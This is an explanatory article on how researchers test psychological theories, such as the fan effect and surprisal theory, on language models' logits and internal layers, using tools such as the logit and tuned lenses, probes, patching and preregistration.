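# Testing theories of human cognition on the logits and internal representations of language models

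## What does it mean to test a theory of the human mind inside a language model?

Psychologists have theories about how people read, remember, judge and count, and some researchers now test those theories on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, people find it harder to classify a whale as a mammal than a salmon as a fish, because a whale looks so much like a fish that the wrong answer competes with the right one. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, asked whether a model's preference for "mammal" when the animal is a whale similarly forms later in its sequence of computations than its preference for "fish" when the animal is a salmon.

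Researchers in these studies use the psychological theory as a working hypothesis. It gives them something definite to look for, but they don't assume it is true of the model, and it can fail the test. Most of these tests require access to the numbers inside a model, which the companies behind the leading systems usually keep private, so researchers have relied on open models, which anyone can download. Most of the models they have tested are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results may not hold for the largest current systems.

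### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Tokens need not match any unit of meaning, whereas psychological theories are usually about words or ideas. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers whose values it learned in training.

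These vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2, the smallest language model that Hu and colleagues tested, has 12 layers, and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, has 126. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the vector for "bat", which might at first carry features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own learned pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. A second step, the feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately through a large set of simple units, or neurons.

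Each layer adds its result to the vector it received:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state entering layer ℓ, and F(h(ℓ)) is what the layer adds to it. Since all the layers add to one running total, it makes some sense to ask how fully a prediction has formed by the middle layers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix that produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose that the input is "A whale is a type of", the wording Hu and colleagues used, and that the vocabulary had only three tokens, with these invented logits:

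| Next token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| fish | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| bird | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. The gap of 1 between "mammal" and "fish" is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Researchers use this number, the log-odds, to measure which of two answers a model favours and how strongly. They also use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next, and often compare it with human reading times.

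### Ways of looking inside

The model only produces a prediction at the end of the stack. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed a way to read one from the middle, called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state at some layer, skips all the layers that remain, and applies the model's final step directly:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix that produces the logits. With this lens, a researcher can compute the log-odds of "mammal" over "fish" at every layer and find the layer from which "mammal" stays more likely. At each layer, the lens gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers contributed nothing. It does not show what else the hidden state contains or whether the later layers use the apparent early guess.

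The logit lens can also mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On two of them, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had most recently read. The lens also favoured some words at middle layers whatever the context. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers; by the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits. Such a bias could seriously distort the whale experiment. If the lens favoured "fish" at middle layers, "mammal" would seem to win late for the whale and "fish" early for the salmon, which is the pattern the theory predicts.

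Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a correction trained separately for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A × h + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's own final output. It uses no human labels, so the correction is unlikely to learn anything the model has not learned. Hu and colleagues ran both lenses on those of their models that had a ready-made tuned lens and got qualitatively similar results, so their findings are less likely to be purely an artefact of the logit lens.

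Lenses can only read out next-token predictions. To look for some other property, such as part of speech or an emotion, researchers train a probe. They label many words and train a simple classifier to recover each word's label from its hidden state. If the classifier succeeds on new words, the hidden states contain the information. However, researchers have to choose the labels in advance, and the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, cautions that the results may not reflect how the model does its own task. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the extreme case of systems that caption images by training a language model on the output of a fixed image encoder. One could call the language model a very complex probe, but its captions would be poor evidence that the encoder represents sentences.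 This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes, which can do little more than draw a straight boundary, although these miss anything a model encodes in a more complicated way.

In representational similarity analysis, a researcher measures the distance between a model's hidden states for every pair of items in a set, derives a second set of distances from a theory, and calculates how well the two sets agree. The 19 animals in the whale experiment would give 171 pairs. A theory that people sort animals by biological kind would place the whale near the cow, while a theory that they sort by appearance would place it near the salmon. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that the result can depend on the layer, how the tokenizer splits the words, and whether a category is represented by its name or by an average of its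 members. The chosen measure of distance may also have no psychological meaning. The psychologist Amos Tversky had already argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgements break the rules any true distance must obey.

All of these methods find correlations. In a causal intervention, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the output changes. In patching, for example, they might save a hidden state while the model processes the sentence about the salmon and insert it at the same place while the model processes the sentence about the whale. If the model now favours "fish", that state carries information that helps decide the answer. Ablation removes a component, and steering pushes the hidden states in a chosen direction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares these techniques to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists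 switch selected neurons on or off with light. It cites the discovery of "induction heads", attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input. Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations, but they do not establish that a component works in the way a psychological theory describes. Removing a layer, for example, may spoil an answer simply because the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

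### What a cognitive theory claims

A cognitive theory describes the processes or representations behind some human behaviour, specifically enough to predict data. It has to explain a finding, such as people's trouble classifying whales, and not just report it. For instance, it might propose that an intuitive answer comes to mind quickly and that slower processing then overrules it.

Theories can make different kinds of claim, which are usually sorted by a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1982 he distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Ku and colleagues illustrate the levels with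 the flight of birds, where aerodynamics defines the problem, flapping and soaring are different procedures for solving it, and muscles, bones and feathers carry them out. Marr's own example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total in whatever order the cashier enters the items. This expectation follows from arithmetic, the problem the machine solves, so one cannot infer from it whether the machine adds in decimal or binary, or whether it contains gears or chips.

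In the whale example, a computational theory would specify which category is correct given what a person knows about the animal, and how confident an ideal reasoner should be. An algorithmic theory would describe how "fish" and "mammal" compete and the order in which each gains support. An implementation theory would identify the brain areas involved. Of these, the algorithmic theory makes the most direct predictions about what should happen across a model's layers. People and models may solve the same problem by unrelated procedures, as Shah and colleagues point out, so agreement at the computational level is no evidence of agreement at the algorithmic level. A claim about brain areas has no obvious counterpart in a model.

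Computational theories can still be very informative about a model's outputs. Ku and colleagues describe work by Tom McCoy and others, who reasoned that because models are trained to predict text, they should do better when the correct answer is common text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. When the researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which appears less often in writing. They made the prediction without using a psychological theory or examining the model's hidden states.

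Engineers chose a language model's training objective, wrote its program and built its hardware, but Keller and Eisenmann argue that this does not settle all three levels, because these facts do not allow anyone to predict everything a trained model can do. Davies and Khakzar add that calling the model's run from input to output its "algorithm" is true but trivial, because the description leaves out whatever procedure the model learned in training. Ku and colleagues place internal methods such as patching and the analysis of hidden states at the implementation level, alongside neuroscience, whereas Davies and Khakzar treat them as ways to study representations and algorithms. The second view suits psychological theories better, since most of them concern representations and procedures, though Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the boundary between the implementation and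 algorithmic levels.

### Three aims

Researchers who run a psychological experiment on a language model may want to explain the model, predict how people will behave, or test a theory about people. These aims are easy to confuse because the same experiment can serve all three. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, draws a similar distinction using a cartoon example in which a model, offered a choice, picks a star. One researcher concludes that the model can "star-ify", another that learning from statistics is enough to acquire the skill, and a third that people might do the same in similar conditions.

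The defining aim of this field is to explain the language model. Researchers take a hypothesis from a theory of human cognition and test it on the model. A failed prediction is evidence against applying the theory to that model, but not against the theory as an account of people.

A model predicts human data well when its numbers closely match reading times, errors or ratings, and a more capable model is not always better at this. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), a model's fit to human data improves at first as the model gets better at predicting words, but later worsens as the model becomes superhuman. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) cautions against choosing a "best model" on predictive power alone, because many different kinds of model can produce similar surprisal values. A good fit therefore reveals little about which procedure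 produced it.

Testing a human theory is harder. Suppose a linguist holds that children could not learn some grammatical pattern without inborn knowledge of grammar. If a model with no such knowledge built in learned the pattern from a realistic amount of text, that would be evidence against the linguist's view. Ong argues that a model's failure would prove much less, since a newer model might succeed. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) examine how models could stand in for such theories and judge that the models' help is currently "quite limited".

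A single study often has more than one aim. Hu and colleagues first looked for competition between answers inside their models, then used the same layer-by-layer measures to predict people's accuracy and response times. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), an analysis of language models' internal organization suggested possible decision strategies, and adding these to existing cognitive models improved their account of human choices.

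### From behaviour to internals

The approach predates ChatGPT. By 2019, according to *Grounded Concreteness* (2026), Richard Futrell and other researchers were treating neural language models as "psycholinguistic subjects". They checked whether the models' surprisal and internal states matched the difficulties and expectations of human readers. As models became able to follow instructions, researchers could give them many more psychology experiments. "Machine psychology", a programme first proposed in 2023, set out to do this by studying only inputs and outputs.

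Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, defend studying only behaviour on practical grounds. Users encounter a model's behaviour, and behavioural tests work on very large models and on closed ones. They also insist on controlled experiments, in which the researcher states what behaviour to expect if the model has a certain ability and what to expect if it does not, then rules out other explanations of the result. A failed test may not mean that the model lacks the ability, because people also make mistakes on problems they can solve.

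Davies and Khakzar compare the later shift to studying models' internals with the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s, when psychologists who had studied only stimulus and response began to study mental representations. In 2025, Ku and colleagues proposed using cognitive science to guide the study of language models, with methods for each of Marr's levels. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still listed the connection to cognitive science as future work and suggested checking whether particular model circuits behave like working memory or the control of attention.

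In *The Other Mind* (AAAI 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues described "a cognitive science paradigm" for interpretability and applied it to the perception of time. They took a law from the study of the senses, under which the same difference seems smaller as a stimulus grows stronger, and used it to predict how similar two years should seem, given their distance from the present. They compared the prediction with ratings from 12 models and with the neurons and hidden states of ten of them. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were closed, so the researchers had only their ratings.

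## How does a psychological theory become a prediction about logits or activations?

Psychological theories are usually about behaviour such as response times and errors, and none is stated in terms of logits or hidden states. To test one on a language model, researchers have to add assumptions that connect the theory to these quantities. Shah and colleagues divide the comparison of models with people into four stages: adapting the human task for the model, choosing how the model's output maps onto human behaviour, measuring the match, and repeating the comparison on other models. Testing a theory on a model's internals takes further steps, which the whale experiment illustrates.

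1. Find something the theory predicts and its competitors do not. Almost any theory predicts that whales are harder to classify than salmon. A theory of two-stage thinking also predicts that "fish" leads at first and "mammal" then overtakes it, while a one-stage theory might predict only that "mammal" builds up its lead slowly.
2. State the linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects a quantity in the theory with a quantity in the model. Here it might be that later layers correspond to later moments in a person's thinking.
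3. Choose the measure and the layers. Hu and colleagues used one measure for how late the correct answer takes the lead for good, and another, "change of mind", for how far the model moves away from an earlier preference for the wrong answer.
4. Write down a rival hypothesis and what it predicts for the same items. "Fish" is a more common word than "mammal", and Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, found that surprisal has a closer relationship with word frequency at a model's lower layers than at its upper ones. So "fish" might lead early just because it is common.
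5. Add controls that separate the hypotheses. If word frequency is the reason, "fish" should also lead early for a cow. A control can also be something that should have no effect at all, such as the placebo factor in one study of jealousy in language models.
6. Plan a causal intervention, and write down what it should do to the output under each hypothesis.
7. Decide in advance which result would count against the theory. If "mammal" led at every layer for the whale and similar animals, for example, the two-stage theory would have failed for that model.

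A failed prediction is informative only if the model can do the task. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) used models trained on child-directed speech to predict how children learn new verbs. Before trusting any prediction, they required the models to have adequate English grammar, to distinguish the sentence patterns that familiar verbs allow, and to treat an invented word as a verb. The models also had to reproduce earlier findings with children.

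### What stands in for reaction time?

Psychologists often infer how hard a task is from how long people take to do it. But a language model sends every token through the same number of layers, so it takes about as long to continue an easy sentence as a hard one. Researchers therefore need a substitute for reaction time, and each candidate requires its own assumption.

| Stand-in | How researchers obtain it | What they assume |
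|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Negative log of the probability of the word that came next | People slow down more for less probable words |
| Logit difference | Final logit of the correct answer minus that of its competitor | People decide faster when one answer is well ahead |
| Settling layer | First layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, read with a lens | Depth in the model corresponds to time in the person |
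| Reasoning tokens | Number of tokens the model writes before its answer | More written steps correspond to more mental effort |

Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, warn that the links between model measures and human measures are often "distal", meaning the two are so different that it is unclear whether the model explains the human data at all.

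A word can have the same surprisal in two cases but very different logit differences. Suppose a model gives "mammal" a probability of 0.30 after "A whale is a type of". The surprisal of "mammal" is 1.20 no matter how the remaining 0.70 is divided among other words. If "fish" has a probability of 0.25, the logit difference between "mammal" and "fish" is only 0.18. If "fish" has a probability of 0.01 and the rest goes to continuations compatible with "mammal", such as "marine", the difference is 3.40. Surprisal therefore suits theories of reading, in which any unexpected word may slow people down, while the logit difference suits theories about choosing between particular answers. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research on logical reasoning in which models had a larger gap between their top two answers on problems that people solved faster.

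The settling layer is appealing because the final logits don't show how the model reached its answer. But Hu and colleagues use the last layer as the score when a model never prefers the correct answer, so an error counts the same as a very late success. Hard items also tend to end with a narrow lead, so a late settling layer may predict slow human responses only because it correlates with low final confidence. To check this, Hu and colleagues predicted the human data from four properties of the final output, then added a measure of change across the layers, which often improved the prediction.

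The check can make a large difference. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between a vision model's settling layer and human reaction time. With the model's confidence held constant, the correlation was 0.16, which is weak but still statistically significant. Part of the drop may come from averaging, since the 0.80 is based on group means, which are less noisy than single trials.

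Researchers also have to decide which human measure a layer should match. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), predictions from early layers best match how long people's eyes rest on a word, while those from later layers best match how long people take to choose between two possible next words. The choice task is meant to capture the full processing of a word, whereas readers often move their eyes on before they have finished processing it.

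Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, vary in how much they compute. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote predicted human response times. The correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 between the averages of seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found positive correlations for two other models on all six tasks. They also describe objections, including that models sometimes write long reasoning for problems as trivial as 2 + 2.

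Item length could also explain a correlation between reasoning tokens and human response times, because people take longer to read longer problems. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), length correlated at 0.67 with human reaction time, and the researchers removed its influence before comparing people with models. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general relationship between reasoning tokens and human response times. A token count measures how much the model wrote, so it cannot test a theory about what happens across the layers.

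When a prediction fails, either the theory or the linking hypothesis may be wrong. Researchers can partly address this by first testing the linking hypothesis on an effect that nobody disputes. Shah and colleagues also recommend using several linking hypotheses and checking whether they agree, although each additional one makes it more likely that the theory will match by chance.

### Why not just read the model's answer?

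Researchers can ask a model the same two-choice questions that psychologists ask people, but its written answers don't show how close each decision was. If a model always writes its most probable answer, it will call a whale a "mammal" whether the log-odds over "fish" is 0.1 or 10. Most people also classify a whale correctly, but the theory is about how difficult they find it. If a capable model gets every item right, its written answers don't show which items were harder.

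Asking a model a question about language tests both what it has learned and whether it can report it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can directly compare the model's probabilities for "are" and "is" as the next word, or can quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model might have learned the grammar and still fail at the second task. Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three styles of prompt on six models, in experiments on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct measurement nearly always did best. Prompted results also agreed less with direct measurement the further the prompt and the task were from next-word prediction. They concluded that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model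 lacks the knowledge.

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) describes a similar case. Llama-2-70B had seemed to do poorly when earlier researchers collected its yes-or-no answers, but its log probabilities favoured the right response on every item. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a single generated answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, partly because "NYC" and "New York City" can both be correct. It proposes scoring all the plausible answers and checking whether the correct ones score higher than the incorrect ones.

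Direct measurement is not always better than prompting, however. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models on sentences in which emphasis matters. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a fine reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences gave better-than-chance results in every model, and better results than prompting in the smaller models. But three of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the sentences, and the largest reached 95.3% with one of the prompts.

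Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce capitals or italics unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable for reasons unrelated to their meaning. If so, stranger markings should harm the sentence probabilities more than they harm the choices, and they did when Pasternak replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of symbols.

Even here, Pasternak compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the reply rather than relying on written answers. Models often assign a higher probability to one position whatever it contains, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a score may then reflect this bias rather than knowledge of grammar. Pasternak presented each pair in both orders and added each answer's log probabilities across the two. A constant bias toward "A" favors the right answer in one order and the wrong answer in the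 other, so it cancels out.

Measuring a model's sentence probabilities and prompting it to judge sentences may not test the same thing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no sign that models draw on their own sentence probabilities when they judge sentences. Pasternak suggests that the probabilities may be more like a test of speaking and the prompts more like a test of understanding.

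### An illustration: the fan effect

In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson had people learn 26 sentences that each said where a person was, such as "A hippie is in the park". The participants then judged whether each of a set of sentences was one they had learned. They took longer when they had learned more facts about the person. Psychologists call the number of facts the fan, and the slowing the fan effect.

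ACT-R, a theory of the mind that Anderson developed, explains the effect as interference. Thinking of the hippie activates every fact connected with the hippie, and each connection is weaker when there are more of them:

strength = S − ln(fan)

S is a constant that the researcher sets or estimates. A weaker connection gives the fact less activation, so people retrieve it more slowly. The *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) adds one to the fan because a concept is also associated with itself, but the example omits this for simplicity.

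Suppose that a researcher puts the sentences in a prompt and has the model complete "The hippie is in the". This is a recall test, and the natural measure is the log probability of a correct place. Now consider a perfect predictor, which remembers every sentence and divides its probability evenly among the hippie's places:

| Facts about the person | ACT-R strength, with S = 2 | Perfect predictor's probability for each place | Log of that probability |
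|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

Both the strength and the log probability fall by 0.69 and then by 0.41. The perfect predictor's log probability falls by exactly ln(fan) even without interference, because several answers are correct. A model could therefore match ACT-R's formula perfectly on this test without having anything like a human memory.

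A recognition test avoids the problem because each question has only one correct answer. The researcher asks the model whether the hippie is in the park according to the list, and measures the log-odds of "present" over "absent". A perfect reader would be equally certain regardless of the fan. Under the linking hypothesis that higher activation goes with higher log-odds, ACT-R predicts that the log-odds fall as the fan increases.

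There is another rival to consider. A model might lean towards "present" whenever the person's name is familiar from the list, and names with a larger fan appear more often. The three hypotheses make different predictions as the fan increases:

| Hypothesis | Log-odds of "present" when the sentence is in the list | Log-odds of "absent" when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Interference, as in ACT-R | Falls | Falls, as people also slow down here |
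| Perfect reading | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Familiarity | Rises | Falls |

Only the sentences in the list distinguish interference, perfect reading and familiarity from one another. A fall would refute perfect reading and familiarity, and a rise would refute interference and perfect reading. A flat line would refute interference for the model being tested, provided the data are precise enough to rule out even a modest fall.

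The researcher would still need to make each place appear equally often, so that only the person's fan varies. To hold familiarity constant, they could compare a person who has three different facts with a person who has two, one of which is stated twice. Both names then occur three times, and the tested sentence occurs once in each case. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) advises using items that are absent from the training data, which rules out Anderson's original items, such as the hippie.

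For the causal intervention, the researcher could block attention from the question to the person's other sentences. If those sentences interfere, the log-odds of "present" should rise towards the level for a person with one fact, whereas they should fall under the familiarity hypothesis. Blocking the same number of sentences about other people should make little difference.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) ran a recognition test much like this one, but without an intervention, in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. They knew of no earlier study of the fan effect in language models. They recreated Anderson's design with 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", pairing people and places at random, and measured the probabilities of "present" and "absent" in Mistral and SOLAR, two open models from 2023 that are small by current standards.

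When a sentence was not in the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability if the list put the person in more places. A larger number of people in the place also lowered this probability in Mistral, though by less, and raised it in SOLAR. When the sentence was in the list, neither number had a significant effect in either model.

The result for the missing sentences is evidence against perfect reading, but interference and familiarity both predict it. Those two theories make different predictions for the listed sentences, and the study found support for neither. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the models could simply look up a listed sentence, which left no uncertainty for the fan to influence. Their choice of measure may also have hidden an effect, because when a model is nearly certain, a fall in log-odds from 6.9 to 4.6 lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.990.

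### Preregistration

Roberts and colleagues made some of their choices after seeing results. They tested six models in a related experiment on typical and untypical members of categories, and continued with the two that showed the expected pattern. To keep only the items a model had judged correctly, they excluded probabilities below a "noise floor" they identified from the data. For missing sentences, the floor was 0.30 in Mistral and 0.45 in SOLAR. Each choice may be reasonable, but excluding low probabilities can change how probability appears to depend on the fan.

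In preregistration, researchers write down their hypotheses, measures, exclusions and analysis and deposit a dated copy before they collect the data. Some researchers have done this for tests of how models represent numbers. Preregistration is especially useful for studies of a model's internals because there are so many combinations of layer and measure to test. With 32 layers and five measures, a researcher could run 160 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight of them would be significant even if there were no effect. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be over 99.9%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true probability is lower, but a researcher who reports only the best layer can still make a chance result look like a confirmed prediction.

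Reporting every result is a partial remedy. Hu and colleagues tried 14 measures of change across the layers on 18 language models and plotted the results together, so readers can see that a measure from one model often explained a substantial part of the variation in a human response and often explained almost none. Preregistration goes further because researchers state in advance which results the theory depends on. For the fan effect, they might name the final log-odds of "present" over "absent" as the only measure for the main test, list the models, and set the smallest decline that would count. They would also settle details that the theory leaves open. If the log-odds is proportional to ACT-R's strength, the drop from one fact to two should be 1.7 times the drop from two to three. If the fan includes the extra one that the tutorial adds, the ratio should be only 1.4. Researchers who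 chose between these predictions after seeing the data would have two chances to match it.

A plan should also cover experiments that do not work as intended. Hu and Wang tested whether a setting for reasoning effort changes how well a model's token counts match human response times. They noted that finding no change would be uninformative if the setting hardly affected the token counts. The setting hardly affected them on arithmetic and had a modest effect on the other tasks. Hu and Wang nevertheless took the steady correlations as support for the view that training fixes how a model allocates its effort. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, because the Bayes factors were 0.41 to 0.43 and moderate evidence of no difference requires a value below one third.

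Preregistration is easier to get around in experiments on models than in experiments on people, because a researcher can run the experiment in an afternoon and write the plan afterwards. It is more convincing if the researcher explores on one model, commits to every choice, and then tests the prediction on new items and on models that nobody on the team has examined.

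## Do models process sentences as theories of human reading predict?

People slow down at words they did not expect. Surprisal theory, which the linguist John Hale introduced in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of reading a word grows with its surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −ln p(word | the words before it)

Suppose a reader has read "The cat chased the" and expects one of three words next, with the invented probabilities below. Suppose also that each unit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to reading time.

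| Next word | Probability | Surprisal | Added reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.8 ms |
| dog | 0.05 | 3.00 | 12.0 ms |
| judge | 0.005 | 5.30 | 21.2 ms |

Readers take 9.2 milliseconds longer on "dog" than on "mouse", which is ten times more probable, and another 9.2 milliseconds longer on "judge", which is ten times less probable than "dog". If reading time depended on probability itself and not its logarithm, the increase from "mouse" to "dog" would be ten times the increase from "dog" to "judge". In 2024 Cory Shain and colleagues analysed more than 2.2 million measurements from six English datasets and found that reading time rose linearly with surprisal. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* cites other researchers who favour a linear relationship with probability, or a mixture of the two.

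Levy justifies the logarithm by assuming a reader who considers many possible sentence structures at once, each with its own probability. A new word rules out some of them. If the surviving structures had a total probability of 0.05, the reader multiplies the probability of each by 20 so that they add up to 1 again. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a set of probabilities has moved, is then ln 20, or 3.00, which is also the surprisal of a word with probability 0.05.

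In surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word depends only on the word's probability, whatever kind of structure the reader has in mind. The theory alone therefore makes no prediction about a model's hidden states, so testing it on a model's layers also requires a hypothesis linking the theory to those states.

### Testing surprisal against reading times

The theory concerns the reader's expectations. Researchers can't observe these directly, so they use a language model's probabilities instead. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) points out that the test therefore depends on how well these probabilities approximate the reader's expectations.

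Long and rare words take longer to read and also tend to have high surprisal, so a simple correlation between surprisal and reading time would prove little. Researchers therefore fit two regressions to the same reading times. The baseline regression uses the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, plus the surprisal of those two earlier words. It includes the earlier words because a difficult word often slows people down on the next word too. The full regression adds the surprisal of the current word, and it should fit better if that surprisal affects reading time.

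The usual measure of improvement is the gain in log-likelihood per word, multiplied by 1,000. A value of 10 on this scale means the full regression gives the measured reading times a probability about 1% higher per word.

As models become superhuman at predicting words, their surprisal fits human reading times less well. Oh and Schuler (2023) reported this for the larger models within a family, whose surprisal especially underestimated how hard names are for people to read. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, found the same trend in 18 of 24 combinations of model family and reading dataset. Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute the worse fit to the models' huge training sets, better long-term memory of training text, and better short-term memory of the current text.

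These results do not refute surprisal theory. If a large model assigns a high probability to a rare surname that most readers would not expect, its probabilities are a poor substitute for the readers' own.

### Surprisal at every layer

Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues suspected that researchers had underrated large models by taking surprisal only from the last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, they read surprisal from every layer of 30 open models with the logit lens, and from 14 of those models with the tuned lens as well. The largest model had 72 billion parameters. They then ran the regression test for each layer on 15 sets of human data, which covered four measures:

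- In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each new word.
- First-pass gaze duration is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it.
- In the Maze task, people choose between two words at every step, only one of which plausibly continues the sentence.
- The N400 is an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

The table shows the average gain from surprisal in the shallowest and deepest fifths of the layers, for some of the data. Gains can be compared within a row but not between rows, because some measures are noisier than others.

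| Human data | Logit lens, shallowest fifth | Logit lens, deepest fifth | Tuned lens, shallowest fifth | Tuned lens, deepest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 9.85 | 2.67 | 8.93 | 2.33 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.18 | 23.77 | 9.70 | 39.63 |
| Dundee, gaze duration | 14.13 | 9.84 | 17.10 | 10.49 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.11 | 6.53 | 16.28 | 5.57 |
| UCL, N400 | 56.86 | 22.58 | 11.31 | 37.11 |
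| Filler sentences, self-paced reading | 7.83 | 14.35 | 8.60 | 13.33 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 6.66 | 10.36 | 8.94 | 14.00 |

Natural Stories gives the clearest comparison because people read the same texts in both tasks. Early layers best predicted how fast people pressed the button, and late layers best predicted how fast they chose between two words. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that early layers match fast responses and later layers match slower ones.

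They also found that when they used each model's best layer, larger models fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better, except on the Maze data from Natural Stories, which larger models fitted worse. This comparison somewhat favours large models, since a model with 80 layers has more chances to produce a good fit than one with 12. The preprint of *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* checks for this by counting how many internal layers of a large model beat the best last layer in its family. With the logit lens, typically about 80% did, so the result did not depend on a few layers that happened to fit well. With the tuned lens, the share was sometimes only about 35%.

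In May 2025 the maintainers of the Natural Stories dataset disclosed that its original release had paired self-paced reading times with the wrong words, one position away. The preprint used the misaligned data and reported that, in 21 models, the gain fell from 23.6 in the shallowest fifth of layers to 7.1 in the deepest. The published version used the corrected data and found a less steep fall. For the tuned lens, which both versions tested on the same 14 models, the gain in the shallowest fifth fell from 16.9 in the preprint to 8.9 in the published version. Early layers still did best, but their surprisal had apparently predicted the reading times of neighbouring words better than those of the right words. Spillover might explain this. *surprisal is Not a Theory* argues that researchers should ask why surprisal succeeded on misaligned data, as well as rerun their analyses.

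### Does depth stand for time?

Several other results do not fit the rule that fast responses match early layers and slow responses match late ones. For the filler sentences, originally used to pad out an experiment, late layers did best even on the fast measures. For one N400 dataset from 2012, early layers did best with both lenses, though all the gains were tiny. For the UCL N400 data, the shallowest layers did best with the logit lens and the deepest with the tuned lens, so the conclusion depends on the lens.

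The preprint also examined slower measures on the UCL sentences. The P600, a brain response 500 to 700 milliseconds after a word, should have matched late layers. But with the logit lens, its gain fell from about 70 in the shallowest fifth of layers to 7 in the deepest. Second-pass gaze duration, the time people spend on a word when their eyes return to it, also fitted the shallowest layers best. The preprint acknowledges that the link between depth and speed seems to hold mainly for the four standard measures.

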